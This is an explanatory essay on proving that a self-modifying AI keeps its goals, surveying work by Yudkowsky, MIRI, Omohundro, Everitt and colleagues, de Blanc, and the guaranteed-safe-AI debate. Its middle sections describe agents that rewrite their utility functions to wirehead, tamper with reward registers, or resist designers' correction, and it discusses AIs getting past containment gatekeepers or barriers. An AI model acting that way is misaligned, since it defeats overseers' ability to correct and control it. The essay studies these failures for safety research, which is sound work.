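# Proving that a self-modifying AI keeps its goals, and the delay this imposes on careful developers

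## Self-improving AI and the demand for proof

Friendly AI is Eliezer Yudkowsky's term for an artificial intelligence designed to have beneficial goals and to keep them as it improves itself. Keeping them is a separate problem, because a system that can rewrite its own code can also change, by accident or on purpose, the part that makes its goals beneficial. Yudkowsky was a research fellow at the Singularity Institute, a non-profit organisation that later became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). He and other writers on Friendly AI came to believe that such a system should modify itself only when it can prove that the change leaves its goals intact. These proofs take time, so a developer who insists on them may finish after a rival who skips them.

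### Programs that rewrite themselves

Self-modification is a system's change to its own code, parameters or design, including building a replacement for itself. Such a change can be ordinary. Suppose a program looks up names in an alphabetical list of a million customers by reading from the top, which takes a million comparisons in the worst case. The program also has a routine that searches its own code for slow parts and writes faster ones. The routine replaces the top-to-bottom search with a binary search, which looks at the middle entry, discards the half of the list that cannot contain the name, and repeats. A lookup now takes at most twenty comparisons. The program after the change is the successor of the program before it.

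Now suppose that another part of the program sometimes adds new customers at the bottom of the list without re-sorting it. The old search still finds everybody, but the new one sometimes throws away the half of the list that holds the name. The new search is far faster and works perfectly on most days, but it is no longer always true that if a name is on the list, the search finds it. A statement like this, which must hold before and after every change, is called a preserved property, or invariant.

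Any self-modifying system also needs an acceptance rule, a procedure for deciding whether to adopt a proposed change. The rule might be "adopt it if it runs faster", which is how the customer program went wrong. It might instead require passing a set of tests, an engineer's approval, or a proof that the invariant still holds.

These concerns matter mainly for recursive self-improvement, in which a system's changes to itself make it better at finding further changes. They would matter much less if programs only improved their search routines. Yampolskiy (2015), in *From Seed AI to Technological Singularity via Recursively Self-Improving Software*, calls self-improving software a dream of computer scientists since the field began. In 1951 Alan Turing predicted that thinking machines would soon outstrip us, according to the timeline in Muehlhauser (2012), *AI Risk & Opportunity*. In *Speculations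 Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), the statistician I. J. Good made the argument people still cite. A machine that far surpasses people at every intellectual activity also surpasses them at designing machines, so it could design even better ones. Good called the result an intelligence explosion.

Good's argument implies that AI capability will rise, but not how fast. MIRI's *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, an undated overview, describes two opposing effects: each improvement makes the system better at finding the next one, but the easy improvements run out. MIRI acknowledged that the net rate is hard to estimate but expected it to be high. Yudkowsky had gone further in 2001, telling designers to plan for a rise to superintelligence within weeks or hours, with no human input during the changes. If he was even roughly right, nobody will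 review each change before it takes effect. The system will have to apply the rule for accepting changes itself, and people will have to choose a good rule beforehand.

### What a proof about a program is

If a tester runs a sorting routine on 1,000 randomly generated lists of whole numbers and every output is correct, a standard statistical rule gives 95 percent confidence that the routine fails on fewer than about 3 in 1,000 lists drawn in the same way. This result does not extend to lists drawn differently. If the routine fails only on lists of more than 65,536 entries, and the tester never draws one that long, even a million passes would not reveal the fault. Testing every possible list is not feasible either, since there are about 2 × 10^96 different lists of just ten 32-bit numbers.

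A formal proof covers all the lists at once. It starts from a specification, the formal statement of what the routine must do. For sorting, it could read: for every finite list L of whole numbers, the routine stops and returns a list M such that

- no entry of M is larger than the entry after it, and
- M contains exactly the entries of L, each the same number of times.

The second condition is easy to forget. Without it, a routine that always returns an empty list would meet the specification, since an empty list is never out of order. A proof of correctness shows only that a program meets its specification, so this useless program could be proved correct.

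The next step is to state the axioms, which are statements accepted without proof. Some concern numbers (of any two, one is at least as large as the other), some concern lists, and some describe what each instruction of the programming language does. The proof is a finite sequence of statements, each of which is either an axiom or follows from earlier statements by a fixed rule of inference. The last statement is that the routine meets its specification.

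Here is the idea for a simple method called insertion sort. Given an empty list, the routine returns it. Given any other list, it sets aside the first entry, x, sorts the remaining entries by the same method, and then puts x back just before the first entry that is at least as large as x, or at the end if there is none. The proof proceeds by induction on the length of the list:

1. For length 0, the output is the empty list, which is in order and has the right entries.
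2. Assume that the routine sorts every list of length n correctly, and take any list of length n + 1. By the assumption, the entries other than x come back in order with none lost or added.
3. Every entry before the place where x goes in is smaller than x, and every entry after it is at least as large. So the whole output is in order.
4. Its entries are x and the others, which are the entries of the original list. So the routine is correct for length n + 1, and therefore for every length.

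That short argument covers infinitely many lists, including ones no tester would think of. A fully formal version would break each step into many smaller ones, too tedious for people to verify reliably, so a program called a proof checker confirms that each line is an axiom or follows from earlier lines by one of the rules. Checking a proof is mechanical, even when finding it took a mathematician months. Because all confidence in the proof depends on the checker, it helps that a checker can be short enough for a person to read in full.

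A proof that a routine sorts every finite list still leaves some doubt. The specification may omit something people wanted. The axioms may describe the machine wrongly; for example, no real computer can sort every finite list, because its memory is limited. The proof checker may have a bug, or the hardware may be faulty. But these sources of error are few, and they stay the same however many lists the routine sorts.

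If the customer program's engineers had tested the new search on a day when the list was in order, it would have passed. A rule that demanded proof would have rejected it, because the proof that binary search works assumes a sorted list, and this list is not always sorted. The same rule would also have rejected a correct search routine if nobody had found a proof for it. The arrangement is similar for a self-modifying AI. The specification states the property to be preserved, the proposed successor is the program being checked, and the change is made only if the checker confirms a proof that the successor meets the specification.

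### From wanting to proving

The field did not demand proof at first. In *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, Yudkowsky (2001) described the field as concerned with AIs that benefit people and do not harm them, whether their abilities are modest or far beyond human. He told designers to assume that Friendliness must survive drastic changes in a system's intelligence, world-view, architecture and philosophy. He had in mind a "seed AI", which is designed to understand, modify and recursively improve itself.

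Yudkowsky's safeguard was that the AI would want to stay Friendly. "If the AI stops wanting to be Friendly," he warned, "you've already lost." He gave the example of a seed AI whose fast sorting algorithm is replaced with a slow one. Even if its memory of the fast one is deleted too, the AI will eventually write a fast one again, because speed serves its goals. Yudkowsky wanted Friendliness to be just as resilient. A rule that programmers impose from outside, like Isaac Asimov's laws of robotics, would not last, because the AI would have no reason of its own to keep it through successive rewrites.

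The analogy is probably weaker than it looks. An AI can find out which sorting algorithm is faster by timing them, whatever its goals are. But if a change damages the goals themselves, the AI will judge the result by the damaged goals and may have no reason to change them back. Yudkowsky partly recognized this problem. He conceded that some circularity may be unavoidable when a goal system evaluates its own parts, and in a footnote he singled out errors in decisions to modify the goal system as a real route to catastrophe. He wrote that such decisions should always get very large amounts of computation and deliberate verification. This is a loose acceptance rule, and it does not require proof.

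Three years later, Yudkowsky was using different vocabulary. *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004) is mostly about what a Friendly AI should aim at, which he took to be roughly what humanity would wish for if people knew more and thought faster. But it opens with the technical requirements, including maintaining "a well-specified abstract invariant in a self-modifying goal system". It also distinguishes two kinds of self-improvement. Deductive self-improvement keeps the invariant with a probability of about 100 percent, while probabilistic self-improvement, such as directed evolution, has no fixed target to keep.

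Yudkowsky didn't think deduction was enough. He listed deductive self-improvement among the easier ways to wipe out the human species if the programmer doesn't understand what the chosen invariant really does. For example, an AI whose invariant is a reward button, pressed when users are pleased, might fill the solar system with ever-larger representations of its total reward. This is the same kind of failure as the empty-list sorter, with far worse consequences. He thought the hard part was designing an invariant that does not end in disaster, and he called maintaining one "relatively straightforward" in theory.

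On his personal website, Yudkowsky later declared everything he had written in 2002 or earlier "completely obsolete", including the 2001 text. He now described a research programme to develop a formal theory of how a mind could modify itself deterministically and precisely, including the part that does the modifying. He illustrated the idea with Gandhi, who would refuse a pill that made him want to kill people because he does not now want people killed. MIRI used the same example in its overview and added the condition that the AI must correctly predict the results of its own changes. Gandhi would still take the pill if he mistook it for an aspirin. A proof about the successor might protect against that kind of mistake, which good intentions cannot prevent.

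According to the overview, MIRI thought such proofs were within reach because code runs on a computer chip, which is almost perfectly deterministic. Nobody can prove how an AI's plans will turn out in the world, but MIRI hoped for very strong guarantees about what the AI is trying to do and how it rewrites itself. It wanted them to be strong because an AI might have to make a million changes to itself in a row without a single catastrophic one.

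Very little of this existed, judging by the Singularity Institute's *Research Areas* (2011), a list of planned research that a blog reposted in April of that year. One item, "Dynamics of Goal Structures Under Self-Modification", concerns the conditions under which an AI's goals will stay the same as it modifies itself. According to the list, giving the AI a top-level goal of keeping its goals the same is "clearly not enough", and nobody had seriously investigated what else was needed. The Singularity Institute called this a deep mathematical issue, which is hard to reconcile with the phrase "relatively straightforward" from 2004.

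Other items on the list concern what a proof would need. Decision theory had little to offer on systems that regularly make radical changes to their own source code. Theorems about an AI's ethics require a formal definition of ethical behaviour, which the Singularity Institute considered a difficult research question. The institute also wanted a provably correct operating system, and a programming language that would let people prove programs correct and still run fast enough for practical use. It believed no existing language did both. Ben Goertzel, the institute's Director of Research in 2008, disagreed with its arguments for needing Friendly AI, according to the Alignment Forum's entry on him.

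### Three questions

The demand for proof raises three questions, and a developer needs an answer to each of them before deciding whether to adopt it.

An AI can clearly prove that its successors keep the property when the change is to a search routine. It is much less clear whether it can do so when the change affects the part of the system that does the proving and accepting, which Yudkowsky insisted on including in his later programme. MIRI could point to one theoretical toy model, the Gödel machine, which rewrites itself only when it has proved that the rewrite is an improvement.

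Developers who demand proof may fall behind rivals who do not. In 2001 Yudkowsky expected Friendliness to add little to the work of building an AI, but that estimate did not include formal proofs. By 2004 he described success as finishing "before anyone else throws something together that only does recursive self-improvement". MIRI also worried about an arms race, which the competitor most willing to trade safety for speed might win.

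The sorting proof suggests a way to reduce the delay. One theorem, proved in advance, shows that the routine works on every list, so nobody has to prove it again for each new one. If one theorem could cover a whole class of self-modifications in the same way, an AI could make any change in that class after a quick check that it belongs there. It is unclear whether the useful changes fall into such classes.

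## What exactly is to be preserved

A rule that accepts only proven changes needs a specification. For a self-modifying AI, the specification could describe any of four things:

- the text of the goal, meaning the formula or lines of code in which the designers wrote it down
- the criterion by which the system chooses between actions
- the system's behaviour on every possible input
- the outcomes it brings about in the world

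Keeping the text of a goal in a successor's code is neither necessary nor sufficient for keeping the goal. Suppose one line of a chess program makes it prefer positions that lead to a win, and a separate routine decides what counts as a win. If a modification edits the routine so that stalemates count as wins, the program will play for stalemates even though the goal line is unchanged. An engineer could also translate the goal line into another programming language without changing any of the program's moves.

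Keeping the behaviour is much safer. If a chess program's successor makes the same move in every position, it plays exactly as well and may be faster. But it can never play better, which defeats the purpose of most self-improvement. A looser requirement, such as that every move is legal, allows better play but also allows a successor that tries to lose.

People ultimately care about outcomes, but outcomes are the hardest thing to prove anything about. MIRI used the example of Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997. Nobody could have proved by inspecting Deep Blue that it would win, since the result also depended on Kasparov. But an inspection might have shown that it searched the tree of possible continuations for winning positions rather than losing ones. MIRI hoped for guarantees of this kind, which concern the criterion an agent uses to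 choose its actions. An agent can recover from a failed tactic by correcting its beliefs about the world and trying again, but damage to the criterion may be permanent.

The criterion also allows the AI to improve. A version of Deep Blue that searches two moves deeper will sometimes choose a different move, but its goal will still be to win.

### Wanting to keep a goal

The usual explanation for why an AI would keep its criterion comes from the computer scientist Steve Omohundro. *The Basic AI Drives* (Omohundro, 2008) describes several "drives", meaning tendencies that sufficiently advanced AI systems will have unless something explicitly counteracts them. One is the tendency to protect their utility function, a rule that gives each outcome a number for how desirable it is.

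He summarized the argument in a short conference talk, published as *AGI-08 Talk* (2009). A change to an agent's own software affects everything it does afterwards, and the agent judges that future by its present goals. If the change alters those goals, its future self will work towards something else, and the result will usually be worse by the present goals. The agent therefore rejects the change, for the same reason that Gandhi refuses the pill. Omohundro's example is a book-loving agent that a malicious arsonist tries to convert to burning books.

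Omohundro allowed three exceptions. A utility function could refer to itself, for instance by rewarding the time during which the stored utility function has the value zero. An agent short of memory might delete parts of its utility function that it never expects to use. He thought both cases unlikely to matter. He was more interested in the third, which he credited to Carl Shulman. An agent in a conflict might change its goals so that it values revenge even when taking revenge leaves it worse off, and show this change to its rival. The change may serve the agent's original goals because it makes the threat of revenge credible.

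Even without these exceptions, the argument only gives an agent a reason to avoid changes that would damage its goals. It does not help the agent recognise those changes, just as Gandhi's values do not help him identify the pill. Omohundro expected self-improving systems to study themselves in detail before changing anything, which should help, but even careful engineers introduce bugs. The demand for proof is meant to enable the agent to recognise damaging changes.

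### Three ways to value the future

An agent's motive to preserve its goals is less automatic than Omohundro's argument suggests, because it depends on the agent judging the future by its present goal and foreseeing what a modification will do. *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (Everitt, Filan and colleagues, 2016) analyzes what happens when one of these conditions fails.

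In their model, the agent does two things at every step. It takes an ordinary action, such as a chess move, and it picks the utility function that it will have at the next step. (In a second version it picks its next policy, the rule that turns everything seen so far into an action.) The utility function scores each step between 0 and 1, and a discount factor γ, also between 0 and 1, makes later steps count for less. The value of taking action a after history h is

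Q(h, a) = E[u(h′) + γV(h′)]

Here h′ is the history after the action and the environment's response, E is the average over the responses the agent considers possible, and V(h′) is the value of everything that follows. The formula doesn't specify which utility function u assigns the scores or which policy produces the future that V adds up. Everitt and colleagues define three value functions that differ on these points.

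- A hedonistic value function scores each future step with whatever utility function the agent will have by then.
- An ignorant value function scores the future with the present utility function, but predicts it as though the present policy will go on choosing the actions, whatever the agent does to itself.
- A realistic value function also uses the present utility function, and it predicts that the modified policy will choose the actions.

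Their example is an agent that plays chess through a text interface and earns rewards for legal moves and wins. It finds a bug that lets it replace its utility function with one that always returns 1. In an invented case that shows the difference, γ is 0.9 and honest play earns an average of 0.6 per step. After the switch, every move has the same utility to the agent, so its play earns only 0.1 per step by the original utility function. The agent can make the switch in the same step as one last honest move.

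| Value function | Value of keeping the goal | Value of switching to "always 1" |
|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | 0.6 / (1 − 0.9) = 6 | 1 / (1 − 0.9) = 10 |
| Ignorant | 6 | 6 |
| Realistic | 6 | 0.6 + 0.9 × 1 = 1.5 |

The hedonistic agent makes the switch. Everitt and colleagues prove that this is optimal for any hedonistic agent, because it achieves the highest possible value, 1/(1 − γ). They warn that, in the worst case, the agent then cares only about surviving to keep enjoying its perfect score. The ignorant agent is indifferent, so it might switch or damage its own circuits, while the realistic agent refuses to switch.

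They also prove that if a realistic agent's first policy is optimal by the realistic value function, then every policy it later installs chooses actions exactly as good, by the original utility function, as those the first policy would have chosen. Suppose the agent considers a new policy that would choose a worse action after even one possible observation. Because the agent gives every observation some chance of occurring, the new policy is worth less than the old one, and the agent does not install it. Any policy it does install is therefore optimal too, and the same reasoning applies at the next step.

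This theorem guarantees that the agent more or less keeps its criterion. The text of the utility function may change, and so may the agent's behaviour where two actions are equally good. The guarantee covers only situations that the agent's own choices can lead to, so it may not hold after a hardware fault makes the agent take an unintended action.

Everitt and colleagues concede that the good performance of realistic agents is "nearly tautological", since the definition of realistic value already contains the original goal. I think the two failures are more informative, because they show that a designer can leave out the motive by accident. The theorem also assumes an agent that knows which of its actions modify it and finds the best policy exactly. A real program could not find the best policy exactly, so it would need some other basis for accepting a successor as good enough, such as the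 proof that a Gödel machine uses.

### When the words of the goal stop referring

The utility functions in this model score sequences of actions and observations, and the set of possible actions and observations never changes. A goal about the world can become unusable when the agent changes its model of the world. *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (de Blanc, 2011) considers an agent that has learned classical physics and wants to keep a region of space at a certain temperature. Its utility function defines temperature by the movement of atoms. The agent then adopts quantum physics, in which atoms are not clearly defined objects and may not appear in its model at all. The goal is still written the same way, but the agent can no longer work out which states satisfy it. De Blanc calls this an ontological crisis, where "ontology" means the agent's model of what exists.

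Defining the goal by the agent's own observations, such as a reward signal, would avoid the crisis, because observations survive any change of theory. De Blanc rejects this because people want the agent to change the world. A reward signal is only a proxy for the changes they want, so an agent might manipulate the signal.

He proposes translating between the models instead. Suppose U gives a utility to each state of the old model, and a map φ turns each state of the new model into a probability distribution over old states. The agent can then score a new state by translating it back and taking the expected value of U. To find φ, he looks for a pair of maps, one in each direction, that let either model imitate the other. Translating a state into the other model, predicting the effect of an action there and translating the result back should give nearly the same prediction as the original model.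 The two models should also predict nearly the same observations. He measures the differences with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ, so that a program can search for maps that minimise them.

De Blanc tested this on a very small case. An agent believes it is in a corridor with four positions and wants to stand at the right end. It can see only whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. It then learns that there are five positions. The best result from ten runs of a simple search matched the old ends with the new ends and split the new middle position about evenly between the two old middle ones. The translated goal gave utility 1 to the right end and 0 everywhere else.

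The old utility function does not determine that answer, although most people would expect it. In the old corridor, "the right end" and "three steps from the left end" were the same place, but in the new one they are not, so the goal could have been about either. De Blanc mentions standing one step short of the right end as a less plausible alternative. His method selects the answer that keeps the structure of the two models alike. This seems sensible for corridors, but it is harder to know whether it would give the right answer for a concept like harm. He describes the method as ad hoc and says it works only for models with finitely many states and is too slow for large ones.

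An acceptance rule is hard to apply when a successor uses a new vocabulary, because a specification written in the old one does not settle whether the successor meets it. The designers can forbid such successors, which would rule out some of the most valuable improvements, or they can include a method of translation in the specification.

### Editing the test

If the system can change its specification or its checker, a successor may pass only because the test has changed. *Deconstructing Superintelligence* (Perrier, 2026) studies an abstract version of this problem, in which a system can modify the tests it uses to recognise its own features. The paper represents the system by three operations: U updates the system, D tells its features apart, and R uses D to produce the system's description of itself.

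A system's self-description R survives an update U if describing the system and then updating the description gives the same result as updating the system and then describing it, so that UR − RU is zero. Perrier proves that if R is built only from the tests D and from operations that the update leaves alone, then UR − RU is a sum of terms that each contain UD − DU. When an update changes the tests, UD − DU is not zero, so the self-description does not survive unless those terms vanish or cancel out. Perrier concludes that such a system remains the same system only relative to something someone has chosen to hold fixed.

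The algebra concerns self-description and does not show that goals must drift, but the conclusion also applies to acceptance rules. If the customer program could change its invariant from finding "every name" to finding "most names", the faulty search would pass. Designers can prevent the system from modifying the specification and the checker, which also rules out improving them. Or they can use the old checker to verify the new one, as in research on tiling agents, which approve successors that have the same goals and the same standard of approval.

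### Goals that should not survive

A method that perfectly preserves an AI's goals also preserves any mistakes in them. Everitt and colleagues point out that if the initial utility function is wrong, a realistic agent will resist its designers' attempts to change it. An agent that accepts such correction is called corrigible, and the theorem showing that realistic agents are stable also implies that they are incorrigible. MIRI's historical example was an AI with the explicit values of 1800, which might now be fighting to bring back slavery. MIRI still did not want values to drift freely, because it expected most random changes to make them worse.

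Its suggestion, close to Yudkowsky's in 2004, was to preserve a way of arriving at values by working out what people would want if they knew more. This method can stay fixed while the values it produces change. But Everitt and colleagues warn that a realistic agent that learns values by overwriting its utility function will want to turn itself into one that no longer learns, because each overwriting is a loss by its present goals. A fixed utility function that takes evidence about human wishes as an input should avoid this conflict.

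A goal can also be wrong in a way that nobody notices at first. Omohundro described a chess robot with an internal register that counts its wins. If its goal is to make that count as large as possible, it can increase the number directly without playing chess. He thought the robot would be safe from this if its goal were about winning games in the world. But the designers still have to express that goal formally, and the robot still learns about its wins through some channel. Everitt and colleagues note that their theorem does not rule out the chess agent tampering with the program that reports its rewards, so the agent could cheat while keeping its utility function unchanged.

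The register is a small example of the gap between specification and intention. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) describes it as difficult to specify a complex problem in an open-ended setting without leaving a substantial gap of this kind. Its example is a requirement that an AI never take an action that may plausibly cause harm to a person. Formalizing this requires defining both harm and causation. Theoretical proposals exist for both, but neither is easy to define in general.

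*The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) is more pessimistic. It argues that no mathematically defined utility function could capture human values, because they are mostly implicit and come from many mechanisms that evolved at different times and respond to different contexts. This seems too strong, since a function can take context as an input and can be arbitrarily complicated. But it is a good argument against expecting a person to write the function down. MIRI agreed that human values are extremely complicated, and suggested that an AI might learn them by observing people and asking questions.

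Proving that a specification is preserved does not correct mistakes in it. A sound acceptance rule will pass any mistake on to every successor, and more capable successors will probably find more ways to exploit it.

A narrower specification is easier to get right. In *Provably safe systems*, Tegmark and Omohundro (2023) want people to remain in charge of writing specifications, with AI helping them notice what they have left out. They suggest starting with requirements that are easy to state, such as that nobody can access a computer without valid credentials, and leaving ones like "don't drive humanity extinct" for later. That order makes sense, but a system could meet a long list of such requirements and still have a goal that nobody wanted.

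### Guarantees about the world

Tegmark and Omohundro want proofs about what an AI can do to the world, not just about computer security. MIRI had thought such proofs out of reach. Powerful hardware would run only proof-carrying code, meaning software that comes with a machine-checkable proof that it meets a specification. In their example of a terrorist group using AI to design and release a virus, neither DNA synthesis machines nor drones would operate without a proof of safety. They argue that even a superintelligent AI cannot do what is provably impossible, and that it cannot fake a valid proof, so people can use proofs from an AI they do not trust.

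Dalrymple and colleagues, who include Tegmark and Omohundro, set out a general framework with three parts. A world model describes mathematically how the AI affects its surroundings. A safety specification states which effects are acceptable. A verifier produces an auditable guarantee that the AI meets the specification according to the world model. The guarantee might be a proof that covers all inputs, or an upper limit on the probability of a violation. The world model is supposed to include every future effect that matters to the specification.

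Critics doubt that anybody can build such a model. In *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, Andrew Dickson argues that physics, chemistry and biology have nothing like complete symbolic rules. Even with such rules, he adds, a prover would need far more accurate data about starting conditions than anybody could collect. Ben Goertzel, whom Yampolskiy quotes in *On Controllability of AI* (2020), worries that a proof based on current physics might become irrelevant when physicists revise their theories. De Blanc raises the same problem for the agent, whose goal may lose its meaning when its theory of physics changes.

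Nora Ammann, a co-author of the Dalrymple paper, replies in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* that a model can be incomplete and still support a guarantee, as long as its predictions are true. A model that predicts only that a temperature will stay below 50 degrees can be right without predicting the exact temperature. Formal-methods researchers call such a model a sound overapproximation, because it allows for everything that could happen and possibly more. Ammann would add a monitor that compares the model's predictions with incoming data and switches to a more cautious controller when they disagree. She also points out that every approach to AI safety relies on assumptions about the world, and that this one at least makes them explicit.

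The disagreement is about whether sound models can be tight enough to be useful. A model on which anything might happen is sound, but it guarantees nothing. Ammann thinks a sound model can be tight enough to be useful in biology. To guarantee that a virus cannot infect people, she argues, it is enough to check each of its proteins against each protein on the surface of human cells and show that no pair lets the virus in. This would also rule out some useful gene therapies, and she accepts that the wider defence system she would build on it is beyond current capabilities.

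In his talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Zac Hatfield-Dodds compares what such biological proofs would require to a thousand years of progress in microbiology. A commenter on Ammann's post, who had turned down co-authorship of the Dalrymple paper, called it "risible" to claim that useful sound overapproximations are feasible. The commenter liked the idea of a monitor but thought it would be pointless for anyone who really had a guarantee. That objection seems weak to me, because if a guarantee depends on a model, there is good reason to check the model.

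Omohundro's reply in the same discussion concedes more and is more convincing. He says that a biosafety board would list the permitted DNA sequences, and the proof would show only that the synthesis machine cannot make any others. Nobody, he says, was proposing to prove which sequences are harmless. The proof then concerns a machine that people designed, and the difficult biology is left to the board's judgement. Ammann also accepts limits: she does not think the approach suits chatbots, because natural language is too open-ended, and she excludes AIs that could discover and exploit new physics. Excluding those AIs largely answers Goertzel's objection, but it also leaves out the superintelligence that Friendly AI was meant to handle.

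Within those limits, the approach changes what has to be preserved. Ammann says the approach does not try to guide or alter the goals of a highly advanced AI, only to contain the system while people get useful work out of it. Omohundro describes a gatekeeper between the AI and the world that allows a proposed action only with a valid proof that the action meets the specification. The AI could then rewrite itself without proving anything about its successors, because the property to preserve belongs to the gatekeeper.

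In 2008, Omohundro warned that an intelligent system treats barriers to its goals as problems to solve, and he called it hopeless to try to block every workaround. A proof can rule out every workaround that its model includes. Omohundro argues that proofs about the software are enough if the AI can reach the gatekeeper only through the digital channels its designers intended. If it can attack the hardware physically, the designers also need a model of the device and a proof that covers such attacks.

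## Why testing each change was thought insufficient

After writing a specification, designers still have to choose how the AI will check each change against it. Engineers usually rely on tests. Yudkowsky thought that tests might be good enough for a single change but inadequate for an AI that makes a great many, because the small risks from each change add up.

He put the argument most directly in an online debate, around January 2013. Kaj Sotala and a co-author, in *Evaluating the feasibility of SI's plan*, had criticised the Singularity Institute for relying on a formal theory of Friendliness, and Yudkowsky answered in the comments. With one unstated premise (the fourth) filled in, his argument runs as follows:

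1. A self-improving AI will make a very large number of changes to itself. Yudkowsky spoke of a billion.
2. If the AI accepts changes by a fallible method, each one has some chance of corrupting its goals.
3. These chances are independent. However many changes have gone well, the next one brings a fresh risk.
4. Nothing repairs the goals once a change has corrupted them.
5. The AI will therefore almost certainly lose its goals, unless its method of accepting changes removes the separate risk from each one.

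In *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI (OPFAI #2)*, Yudkowsky (2013) illustrated the limits of testing with an evolutionary algorithm, which produces many variants of a program and keeps those with the best average score on a set of problems. A variant might be slightly faster than its parent but behave disastrously in one situation in a million. The algorithm would keep it, because the disaster would hardly lower the average even if the test problems included that situation. Yudkowsky concluded that such methods do not suit changes that could cause a catastrophe.

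### The arithmetic of repeated risk

If each change has a chance p of corrupting the goals, given that all the earlier changes left them intact, then the chance that the goals stay intact through all n changes is (1 − p)^n.

Suppose one proposed change in a thousand would damage the AI's goals, and testing misses one in a thousand of these. About one accepted change in a million is then damaging, so p is about 10⁻⁶. After a million accepted changes, the chance that the goals are still intact is only about 37 percent.

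| Chance of damage per change | After 1,000 changes | After 1 million | After 1 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁻⁶ | 99.9% | 37% | practically 0% |
| 10⁻⁹ | 99.9999% | 99.9% | 37% |
| 10⁻¹¹ | over 99.9999% | 99.999% | 99% |

The bottom row shows that Yudkowsky's claim that any independent risk adds up to near certainty is too strong. But testing could hardly establish a risk as low as 10⁻¹¹. The designers would need about 300 billion trial changes with no corrupted goals, by the statistical rule from the sorting example, which is 300 times as many changes as the AI would ever make. They would also need an infallible way to tell whether each trial had corrupted the goals.

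Now suppose that a single proof checker approves every change. With probability ε the checker is faulty and the goals are lost. Otherwise, it never approves a damaging change. The goals therefore survive with probability 1 − ε, however many changes are made. If ε is 1 percent, they have a 99 percent chance of surviving one change and the same chance of surviving a billion. Proof is meant to let the designers take the risk once instead of with every change.

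Random hardware errors would bring back a small risk at each check, but repeating the check can reduce it. If such an error makes the checker accept a bad proof once in a million runs, two independent runs will both accept it about once in a trillion. Even if every proof were bad, the total risk over a billion changes would be only about 0.1 percent. Running the same tests twice helps much less, because tests that miss a fault once will usually miss it again.

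The risk per change might also fall as the AI improves. The chance of at least one failure is never more than the sum of the separate risks, so if that sum stays below 1 percent, the AI has a better than 99 percent chance of keeping its goals, even over infinitely many changes. For example, if the first change carried a risk of 0.4 percent and each later one carried half the risk of the one before, the total would never exceed 0.8 percent. A slower decline also makes a large difference. If the risk is 1 percent for the first change, a half of 1 percent for the second, a third of 1 percent for the third and so on, about 81 percent of such AIs would keep their goals through a billion changes. An AI that became better at checking its own work might achieve such a decline, but its ability to check its successors might not keep up as they became more complicated.

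The third premise, independence, is also questionable. Suppose there is a 50 percent chance that the designers' tests catch every kind of damaging change the AI will ever propose, and a 50 percent chance that the tests leave a risk of 10⁻⁶ per change. After a billion changes, the AI's chance of having kept its goals is about 50 percent, far better than the table suggests. Yudkowsky's conclusion requires that the tests have almost no chance of catching every kind of damaging change. This is plausible for an AI that keeps redesigning itself, since its designers wrote the tests with earlier designs in mind.

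### The comparison with computer chips

Yudkowsky's model for doing better was the computer chip. In *Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk* (2008), he considered a chip with 155 million transistors. The manufacturer cannot patch the chip after selling it, and if each transistor had a one-in-a-million chance of a design fault, the chip would have 155 faults on average. Yudkowsky pointed out that engineers validate chips by formal proof, which people guide and a machine verifies. He observed that a formal proof with ten billion steps is as reliable as one with ten. A person checking ten billion steps would almost certainly miss an error.

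Machines of the time could not do the whole job alone, because the number of possibilities they had to search grew exponentially. Yudkowsky hoped that an advanced AI would combine people's ability to invent large designs with a machine's reliability in verifying every step. He suggested this as one way for an AI to remain knowably stable in its goals through many changes.

By a theorem in computer science, no general procedure can determine, for every possible program, whether it multiplies correctly, let alone whether it has good goals. Yudkowsky (2006) answered in a draft of the chapter that an AI could limit itself to successors that it can analyse. Engineers build chips that multiply reliably by choosing designs they understand, and a civil engineer can design one bridge that will certainly carry 30 tons without working out how much weight an arbitrary structure will bear. The AI's acceptance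 rule would be sound, since it would never adopt a change that lacks the required property, but incomplete, since it would have to reject some good changes that it could not prove safe.

Chip makers have strong reasons to want proofs. A division fault in Intel's Pentium chip, which came to light in 1994, led the company to write off $475 million. Yet chip makers rely on proof only in part. According to the IMA's *Predicting Performance*, an article on chip verification, the proofs are so large that engineers cannot reason about an entire chip. They prove that key functions are correct and test the larger design. Chip designers also have an easier specification than AI developers, since everyone agrees on what correct multiplication is.

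In Open Philanthropy's *Conversation about MIRI strategy* (2013), Luke Muehlhauser drew what he called an imperfect analogy with autopilot software. Autopilot designers want guarantees about the software's behaviour, so they choose a very different architecture from the one that would solve the problem with the least effort. The analogy suggests that AI designers have to plan for proof from the start.

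### Forty percent safety

Sotala and his co-author thought that the Singularity Institute should also develop safety measures for "heuristic" AIs, which combine many imperfect methods that work in practice but have no single theory behind them. In their rough illustration, the institute might have a 10 percent chance of achieving complete safety, but they would prefer a 40 percent chance of achieving a measure that is 40 percent safe. The imperfect measure would give a 16 percent chance of a good outcome (0.4 × 0.4), compared with 10 percent for complete safety. They wanted people to pursue both approaches.

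Yudkowsky replied that the 40 percent figure was wrong. If the measure leaves a separate risk at each change and the AI makes a billion changes, the chance of disaster is close to 100 percent rather than 60, and the 16 percent shrinks to almost nothing. He believed that people content with 40 percent would never study the problem closely enough to discover this. He also denied that he was seeking perfect safety. He thought an AI could still fail even with proof, but was bound to fail without it.

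This is a good reply to anyone who would rely on tests to approve a billion changes. It is weaker against some of the methods Sotala and his co-author had in mind, such as tools for confining an AI before it begins to improve itself rapidly, which would not have to keep working through a billion rewrites. The two critics also accepted that the institute would be right to bet on theory if an intelligence explosion were certain to follow soon after the first general AI. They doubted that anyone could be so certain, and remarked that an intuitive estimate of 99 percent should usually be read as 70. Both sides agreed, as one commenter noticed, that heuristic methods would probably not keep an AI friendly through an explosion, but they disagreed about whether one would come so soon.

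Other commenters argued for several layers of protection, so that an error in one would not be fatal. If two independent barriers each fail 10 percent of the time, both fail together only 1 percent of the time. An opponent answered that a superhuman AI would find some weakness that no human had thought of and get past every barrier at once. The defender of layers complained that this credited the AI with magical powers. The independence that lets one barrier hold when another fails is a disadvantage with repeated changes, because every change is another opportunity to fail.

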